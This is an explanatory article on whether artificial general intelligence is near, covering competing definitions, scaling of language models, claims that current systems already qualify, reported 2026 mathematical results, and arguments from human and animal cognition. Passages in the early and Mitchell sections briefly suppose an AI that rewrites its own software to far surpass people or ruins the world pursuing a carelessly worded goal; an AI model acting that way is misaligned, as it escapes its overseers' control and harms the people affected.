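# Deflationary and speculative views of artificial general intelligence, and what human and animal cognition imply about its timing

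## What the two views disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers, companies and governments define the term differently, and some scientists think it has no clear meaning. People who hold the speculative view think that general intelligence is a capacity machines can have to varying degrees, and that AGI is near or already here. People who hold the deflationary view think that intelligence is less unified, less general or more dependent on body and culture than people assume when they talk about AGI. They usually also doubt that AGI is near, but that is a separate claim, and some of them do not accept it.

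The label "speculative" comes from a critic. In the *Science* essay *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2024) applied it to a set of beliefs common among AI practitioners: that intelligence consists in optimizing for a reward or goal, that a machine with enough of it could improve its own software and soon far exceed people, and that such a machine might cause a disaster by pursuing a carelessly worded goal. She contrasted these beliefs with the outlook of people who study human and animal minds. A person can expect AGI soon without accepting all of these beliefs, and few who expect it soon would call their own view speculative. The opposing positions have no agreed name. "Deflationary" fits because they all shrink the notion of general intelligence in some way, but the people who hold them may not use the term. The two sides also don't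 divide neatly into computer scientists and psychologists, since Yann LeCun, who helped pioneer the methods behind current AI, denies that human intelligence is general.

### The general aim from 1955 to the language models

The founders of AI wanted general intelligence from the start. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their application contains the first recorded use of the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. They proposed to work from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

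Some early researchers thought a couple of decades might be enough to build artificial general intelligence, partly because of what they believed about chess. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that describes the founders' faith that understanding the essence of great chess would mean reaching the core of human intellect. That faith assumed that the same few principles underlie all intelligent behavior, which is now disputed.

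Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first reasoning programs, made a prediction that appears in almost every history of AI. He wrote in a 1965 book that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traced the sentence to 1960 and found it in a passage about economics, where Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But this context qualifies Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one, because people can keep a comparative advantage even over machines that do everything better.

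The evidence for the other prediction is weaker. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting, within three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", one able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers commonly said they needed 15 years. Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when it appeared and later called it "made up", and Muehlhauser lists plain errors elsewhere in the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky had nonetheless written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The overconfidence was therefore real but not universal. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within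 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer.

By the mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard the problem was and turned from general problem solvers to expert programs, which apply specialists' knowledge to a single domain. R1, the first to succeed commercially, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. AI researchers went on to succeed at one narrow task after another. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it lacked the rest of human intellect, which the field's founders had supposed would come with such a victory.

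Researchers who wanted to return to the original aim gave it a new name. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. In a passage quoted by a Stack Exchange contributor, he wrote that what mattered was whether such systems could replace human brains in tasks from running a factory to planning a battle. The term spread through other researchers. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought was too controversial. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" instead. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, a statistical factor that captures the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together.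 He also accepted that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, a point critics of the term now make, but held that some systems can be more general than others.

Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term "AGI" was introduced, calls it "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, because it divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games. Some of the work on games later helped advance the field. AGI remained an obscure pursuit until leading AI companies adopted it as their main goal.

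By then, deep learning had changed what AI systems could do. A deep-learning system is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic units arranged in many layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. To train it, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and slightly adjusts every connection strength to reduce the error. After many repetitions the network does the task, although nobody has written down the rules it follows.

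A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning system that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then usually train it further by reward, so that it becomes more likely to give answers that people or automatic checks score highly. One example is GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was prominent when Mitchell wrote. A single LLM can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. This breadth made the general aim look reachable again. But it could come from one general capacity or from a very large stock of particular skills, a question that did not arise with Deep Blue.

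Human intelligence is the usual standard for AGI, and comparative cognition is one way to study it. Researchers in this field use experiments to compare the mental abilities of different species. They may give chimpanzees, crows and small children the same puzzle, then change one detail at a time to learn what each relies on. Such experiments provide evidence about whether human intelligence is one capacity or many, and how much of it other animals share.

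An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist. A single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so careful forecasters give probabilities by year, such as a 10% chance by one date and a 50% chance by a later one. In a companion study of timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) chose to forecast what machines will be able to do and to leave open how they will do it. He reasoned that capabilities matter more for weighing benefits and risks, and are probably easier to predict than the technical methods behind them. This choice affects the whole dispute, because a discovery about how human intelligence works then changes the forecast only if it is also evidence about what machines will be able to do, and when.

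### What counts as AGI

Simon's prediction covered any work people can do, while later definitions of AGI include only "cognitive" tasks. Mitchell notes that AGI's proponents narrowed the definition because building a program that wins at chess turned out to be much easier than building a robot that folds laundry. This is an instance of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse.

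In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the remaining definitions along two axes. One axis separates systems that can already do tasks from systems that can learn to do them. The other is the range of tasks, which may be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important tasks people can do. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a very wide definition, covering every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 for measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, defines AGI by performance, as does OpenAI in its charter. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI and aim for what they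 call superhuman adaptable intelligence.

| Proposed by | The standard | Doing or learning | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | Doing | Anything computable |
| Hassabis | "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Doing | Anything people can do, physical tasks aside |
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Doing | Important things people do |
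| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Learning | A human-like range |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Speed of adapting, up to better than human skill | Learning | Anything people can do, and useful tasks they cannot |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a company trains a model on every kind of office work and then freezes its connection strengths. The model drafts contracts, keeps accounts and writes software without supervision, better than the staff did. If such work makes up most of what employers pay for, the model meets OpenAI's definition. Then the government replaces the tax code. An accountant reads the new rules and can apply them after a few weeks of practice, but the model keeps making mistakes until its developers retrain it on many thousands of worked cases. By Chollet's measure, it is a poor learner and a long way from human-like intelligence.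 Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Some definitions also divide AGI into levels. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" AGI up to "Superhuman". They placed ChatGPT at "emerging" because it equaled or somewhat surpassed an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks, Scientific American reports. On that scale, a weak form of AGI already existed in 2023. But the researchers did not specify which tasks to use, or how many of them a system must master to count as general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come to doubt that AGI will have a distinct moment of arrival, and said in 2024 that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year. Forecasters who seem to be decades apart may be using different definitions,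 so anyone comparing their timelines has to check the definitions first.

### Three deflationary claims

Choosing a definition does not settle the disagreement, because the deflationary view also includes factual claims. The three main claims are that human intelligence is not general, that it depends on evolution, body and culture, and that current AI systems fall far short of it. A person can accept any one of these without the others, and they have different implications for when AGI might arrive.

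Denying that human intelligence is general does not imply that artificial general intelligence will arrive late. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, for example, but the rapid change that lets them do so also makes them bad at long-term planning. If humans have only a limited set of abilities, matching them would be easier for a machine than achieving true generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, also deny that people are general, but still want the field to aim at systems that can learn to exceed people at any human task.

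The same denial can even imply that AGI will never arrive, if AGI is defined broadly enough. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm does best on every possible problem, and conclude that AGI is out of reach if it means competence at literally anything. Machines that outperform people at every paid job could still arrive. Predicting a later date for such machines requires the further premise that abilities do not transfer, so each missing one takes separate work. Deep Blue's chess ability fits that premise well, but it is much less clear whether LLMs do.

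Mitchell argues that human intelligence developed to fit a particular way of life and rests on bodily experience and on other people. One can accept this account of where human intelligence comes from and still expect AGI soon, for example because an LLM learns from the written record of human culture and so starts with much of what culture has built up. The account is a reason to expect AGI later only if some part of what evolution, bodies and social life gave people is both necessary for human-level performance and hard to supply to a machine in any other way. That condition concerns engineering as much as biology, and it needs a separate argument.

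Of the three claims, the judgment that current systems fall far short bears most directly on timing. It does not depend on the other two. Someone could think human intelligence is fully general and in no way tied to a body, and still hold that LLMs lack something essential, such as continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. But estimating a date requires knowing how fast the gap is closing as well as how wide it is. A wide gap that is closing quickly may mean AGI sooner than a narrow one on which nobody is making progress. Such judgments also go out of date, unlike arguments about human evolution, which do not depend on which model is newest. A fair assessment of GPT-4 in 2024 is weak evidence about a model released two years later.

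The deflationary case for a late date is strongest when it combines the last two claims: machines lack exactly the abilities that evolution, bodies and social life supply, and more training of the present kind will not provide them. Together, these claims would explain why the gap should last. They are also risky, because a system that acquired the missing abilities from more text, computation and reward would count heavily against them.

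The speculative view also combines separate claims, since a person can believe that machines can have general intelligence without expecting it soon. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Muehlhauser found that McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the work still needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

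## The case that AGI is near or already here

People who think AGI is near or already here tend to judge intelligence by results. On this view, a system is intelligent to the extent that it reaches its goals, whatever it is made of and however it works. The best-known version is Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's success at reaching goals in many environments. An agent is anything that acts and gets information back, so a person, an ant colony and a computer program all qualify. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and found that they shared an emphasis on success in situations the agent could not fully anticipate.

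### Intelligence as a formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned the definition into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

In words, an agent's intelligence is the total of its expected scores in all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything it has observed so far.
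- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward stands for the agent's goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, a measure of its complexity.
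- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), or about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. A chess program collects reward only in environments that amount to chess, so its total score stays close to zero however well it plays. To score highly, an agent has to work out which environment it is in and adapt, because it must use the same rule π in all of them.

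Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The weighting is also disputed. Legg and Hutter justified it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The places where people most want competent machines, such as offices and kitchens, get almost no weight because simulating them would take a very long program.

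The formula still matters to the dispute because it contains no term for a body, an evolutionary history or a resemblance to people. Legg and Hutter thought it superfluous or wrong to add limits on resources, so an agent is no less intelligent for using a great deal of energy. Under this measure, machines can have any amount of intelligence, and the human level has no special standing on the scale.

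### The argument from scale

People who expect AGI soon think deep learning has supplied a method for building it, because one kind of training, given more computation and data, has improved models at many things at once. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that developers' many techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data.

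Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictors. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A developer gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this number over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

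In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in data, model size and training compute (the total arithmetic that training takes). In a power law, multiplying the input by ten always multiplies the output by the same factor. For compute the factor was about 0.89, so ten times the arithmetic lowered the loss by about 11%. The gains were expensive, but developers could estimate them before paying for a larger model. The programming podcast CoRecursive uses Kaplan's result to explain why adding more processors worked so well.

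A lower loss should bring more than better guesses about text, because varied text is hard to predict without other abilities. For example, a model has to get a sum right to predict the last line of its working. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore regards language as an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if any method for solving it could also be used to solve every other problem in the class. Agüera y Arcas argues that a machine that has mastered language will also have a much broader capacity.

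Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the AI researcher Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because LLMs could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs general even though they were barely articulate. By this standard, AGI arrived before the models were very useful.

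People can reason without language. Brain damage can take away a person's ability to speak or understand words but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this, but he says that LLMs do not separate language and reasoning so cleanly. The medical evidence does not rule out a machine learning to reason from language. The word "complete" is still stronger than his evidence supports. Users can ask an LLM about anything, but its answers are not necessarily good, and text may be a poor guide to skills that people seldom write down.

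After pretraining, the prediction stage, developers also improve models by training them with rewards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks that a program can mark, such as solving mathematics problems or writing software that must pass a set of tests. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it draw on that knowledge, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools, lets it apply what it knows.

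Recent models suggest that progress can continue for a while even if pretraining stalls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. The company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) found that among downloadable models with the same loss, index scores rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

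Progress in pretraining has recently sped up. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at the evaluation group METR, analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All the models were measured on company code not used in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

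The speed-up may have less dramatic explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. The steep part of the curve might therefore reflect a single period of catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. METR found that two broad indices of capability did not depart from their trends when the loss did, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output. The data are good evidence that pretraining can still improve models, but much weaker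 evidence that the new pace will last.

A model's skills are harder to predict than its loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster can extend the loss curve and still not know whether the next model will be able to run a company or only write better code.

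It is also uncertain how much reinforcement learning improves a general capacity rather than the skills it targets. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found that progress sped up on three of them when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, progress continued at a constant rate. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If the training had raised one general capacity, progress on this test should have sped up too. One test is weak evidence, though, and scores on it were still rising.

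### The argument that current systems already qualify

Nobody needs a forecast if AGI already exists. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, argued that it does in a *Nature* Comment in February 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps, and Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego sets out the evidence. The argument runs as follows:

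1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. It needs breadth, across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
2. Individual people have general intelligence. It therefore cannot require perfection, mastery of every field or superhuman ability, since no person has these. Nor does it have to work the way a brain does.
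3. People judge one another's intelligence from behavior, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head. Machines deserve the same treatment.
4. Current LLMs hold adequate conversations, and in a 2025 Turing test judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. LLMs also perform at expert level, with gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
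5. So insofar as individual people have general intelligence, current LLMs have it too.

Chen and his colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think clear cases are enough to work from, since people plainly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. They also describe a superhuman tier of evidence, which consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They do not say that LLMs have reached this tier, and few humans have.

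The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, considers the second premise the important one. Chen and his colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody has it, which they consider too far from most discussion of AI. Their argument therefore can't refute the deflationary claim that human intelligence is not general. Someone who holds that claim could still accept their comparison of LLMs with humans and conclude that LLMs have as broad a bundle of abilities as people do. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. The difference matters because many definitions of AGI require a system to match people at nearly everything, and a system could be quite general without doing that.

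Several objections concern what the first premise includes. One is that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and his colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Daniel Story answers at Daily Nous that Chen and his colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do, so they cannot dismiss a demand for human motor skills as anthropocentric. Will Conner adds that a body may matter because it lets an agent act and adapt to the response, as Hawking could. Story's point is sound but limited, because a definition of AGI can exclude tasks that need movement, as Hassabis's does. Conner's is harder to answer with thought experiments, since it concerns how an intelligence develops.

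Conner also objects to the Comment's treatment of agency. Chen and his colleagues concede that LLMs do not form their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it spoke only when consulted. Conner replies that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that the oracle example merely assumes it does not. On slow learning, the Comment says that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That is right if intelligence means present performance, but it begs the question against Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

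The third premise has drawn the most fundamental criticism. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any typed test, yet no one would call it intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist in behavior. He argues that when people infer intelligence from another person's behavior, they rely on knowing that a human brain produced it. Maudlin has shown that behavior does not define intelligence, but it can still be good evidence of intelligence. As he acknowledges, such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so a system small enough to exist has to produce its replies in some other way.

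*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), one of the replies that *Nature* published, argues that only the human mind is a black box. Vannacci reasons that engineers know an LLM works by statistically optimizing token prediction, so nobody needs to suppose that it understands anything. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain its behavior. No machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does has a physical explanation. By the same reasoning, a complete neuroscience would rule out human intelligence. Engineers can also know how they trained a network without knowing what procedures it has learned. Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, says that researchers do not understand why they succeeded.

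A related complaint is that LLMs only recombine patterns in their training data. Readers debated this in reply to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One said there are strong theoretical reasons to believe that LLMs only interpolate, meaning they fill in between examples they have seen, but added that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples doesn't hold in networks this large, because their inputs vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the training examples. This reader added that LLMs can pick up new patterns from a prompt. Evaluating the complaint therefore requires a clearer test of novelty, and hard unsolved problems come close to providing one.

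The fourth premise depends on test scores. Chollet argued in 2019 that such scores measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contrasts this position with "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues made an early case for GPT-4's generality based on its work in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus extend the criticism, saying that developers train on material resembling the tests and that models which score well can fail when conditions change slightly. When people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often matched, but people held back where evidence was thin, while the models stayed confident. Quattrociocchi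 and colleagues also use Legg and Hutter's definition against the Comment, arguing that a fixed set of exams is not the wide range of environments the definition requires.

That criticism weakens the inference from exam results to general intelligence, but it does not show that LLMs lack it. The criticism also relies partly on economic estimates that can go out of date, such as one that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years.

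### GPT-6 Astra and the proofs of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, but Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% of OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a command line. Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do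 himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

The stronger evidence comes from research problems that no person had solved. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6. The result implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find answers even slightly better than the standard approximations, meaning no fast method can do it in every case unless a large class of famously hard problems also has fast solutions. OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

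That judgment bears on an argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who had discounted earlier AI solutions to the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems on the grounds that they mostly recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. Neither explanation fits the Unique Games proof. The proof is also a counterexample to Goertzel's complaint about creativity, at least within mathematics. But an invention in one field is evidence of depth in that field, and does not show that the same system could manage a warehouse or comfort a child.

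In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), an article in Understanding AI, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Claude had no existing proof to retrieve, so the work tested its ability to reason at great length. Alpöge also contributed, guiding the approach until, in words quoted by Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

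These results also affect the argument by Chen and his colleagues, who in February claimed only the conversational and expert tiers of evidence for LLMs. By the end of the year, AI had produced the kind of breakthrough they had placed in the superhuman tier. The breakthroughs came from different systems, though, and AGI Society warns against adding up such achievements as if they belonged to one system. Its example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it.

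In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested one system, Astra, on a wider range of questions. They gave it 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert about a day or less. Astra reached the correct final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Astra could not have memorized the unpublished solutions, and 49 correct answers are hard to attribute to luck or to one well-practiced method. However, physicists had already decided what was worth calculating and what would count as an answer, which is often the harder part of research.

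Mathematics and theoretical physics are also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because a program can often check the work. A manager's decision or a teacher's lesson may take years to judge, and people may never agree on how good it was. Someone who thinks AGI is near can reply that developers do not need a perfect way to grade each kind of work if reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over to the rest. Neither a proof nor a falling loss can establish how much carries over, so researchers have to measure it on those other kinds of work.

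## The case that general intelligence is evolved, embodied and social

Many people who study human and animal minds doubt that skills learned on problems whose answers can be checked will carry over to everything else people do. They see human intelligence as a collection of abilities that evolution, bodies and societies have shaped together. The 2024 *Science* essay by Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, is the best-known short statement of this view.

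### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell wrote the essay as a contrast between two outlooks, but its second half amounts to an argument in five steps.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence is not a quantity on a single scale. It combines general and specialized abilities, mostly adapted to one evolutionary niche (the way of life a species has evolved to lead). | Mitchell's report of what most cognitive scientists would accept |
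| Important parts of human intelligence depend on bodily and emotional experience. | Evidence from psychology |
| Individual intelligence depends heavily on society and culture. Understanding and learning from other people probably matters more to success than an individual's power to optimize. | Evidence for the first sentence, judgment for the second |
| Human goals grow out of innate needs and social surroundings, and more intelligence gives people more insight into what others intend. A superintelligent machine that ruins the world to make paper clips is therefore a poor model of intelligence. | Inference from people to machines |
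| A machine with human-level intelligence would probably lack the access to its own software that it would need to make itself far more intelligent. | Inference, by analogy with people, who cannot easily re-engineer their brains |

All the evidence here is about people, and a forecast would depend on extending it to machines. Mitchell hedges that inference with words such as "if" and "likely".

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer, a colleague of Mitchell's at Santa Fe, tested whether LLMs vary along a single scale. He treated models like people taking a set of mental tests and calculated how much of the variation in their scores one factor could explain. In people, one factor typically explains 40% to 60%. For 19 models on five benchmarks, it explained 90%, so by this measure LLMs vary along a single scale more than people do. On a set of four benchmarks, however, the share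 fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when developers had begun training models to reason at length.

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer also gives reasons to distrust the high figures. Later models beat earlier ones at almost everything, they learn from overlapping text, and developers tune them for known benchmarks. A single factor can also summarize many separate abilities that happen to improve together. For forecasting, this last possibility weakens Mitchell's first step, because machines could reach human level on every component of intelligence even if intelligence is not a single thing.

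Mitchell now puts more weight on society than on the body. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she called herself "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thinks having one makes learning more efficient. She said that people's generality comes more from their place in a society than from their individual intelligence, and that LLMs do not yet have the kind of world models, or internal pictures of how things work, that let people make sense of new situations. If intelligence required a body, AGI would have to wait for good robots, but if a body only makes learning more efficient, developers can partly make up for the lack of one with more data, where the data exist.

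Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University, replied to Mitchell in a comment that accompanied his Chinese translation of the essay. He argued that embodied experience and general intelligence are compatible, because a system may need particular experience to master a particular field and still learn every field in the same general way. Xu also objected to the paper-clip example, because AGI researchers outside the famous companies have long worked on systems that learn several conflicting goals from their surroundings. His first point is sound, but it shows only that a general learner is possible, not whether a machine can get the experience that such a learner would need.

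Mitchell's step about goals concerns the danger of AGI more than its timing, and it has a gap. Intelligence may well bring insight into what other people want, but someone can use that insight against them, as a good swindler does.

The step about self-improvement bears on timing because some short forecasts assume that AI will speed up its own development. The analogy with people is weak here, since nobody can copy a brain, alter the copy and compare the two, but developers do this with neural networks all the time. They also improve models without understanding what each connection does, so a machine might not need to understand itself to improve itself. Mitchell adds that people have raised their effective intelligence collectively, through computers, schools and libraries. A large group of AI systems might do the same by inventing better tools and training methods. In an interview for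 Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she said that her son, who is completing a doctorate in machine learning, worries that AI will soon do all the research in his field. She didn't know whether she would think the same in his place.

Mitchell's last argument is that intuition is a poor guide to what AGI would be able to do. Various scholars expected that a machine would need general, human-level intelligence to win at chess, translate or hold a conversation, and each time they were wrong. But intuition also led Mitchell to underestimate AI. She told Quanta Magazine that she "never would’ve dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI to where it is now.

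### A comparison with animals from 2019

In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues compared AI with animals as well as with people. They defined general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of cognitive resources on a wide range of tasks, and thought many animals were well ahead of any machine by that standard. Bees learn from one another, migratory birds navigate across continents, and crows and their relatives have remarkable memories and use tools. DeepMind's AlphaGo, by contrast, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself and could not apply what it had learned to anything else.

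An octopus, a bird and a computer program can't all attempt the same puzzle, so their intelligence is difficult to compare. Shevlin and colleagues suggested comparing more abstract abilities: transferring information from one domain to another, retaining it over long periods, and correcting errors. They did not run this comparison as an experiment, but they concluded that AI systems "do not come close to biological entities on any of these metrics" and that even the most ingenious "fall dramatically short of the wide-ranging general intelligence found in many animals". That was a reasonable judgment in 2019, but parts of it are now out of date.

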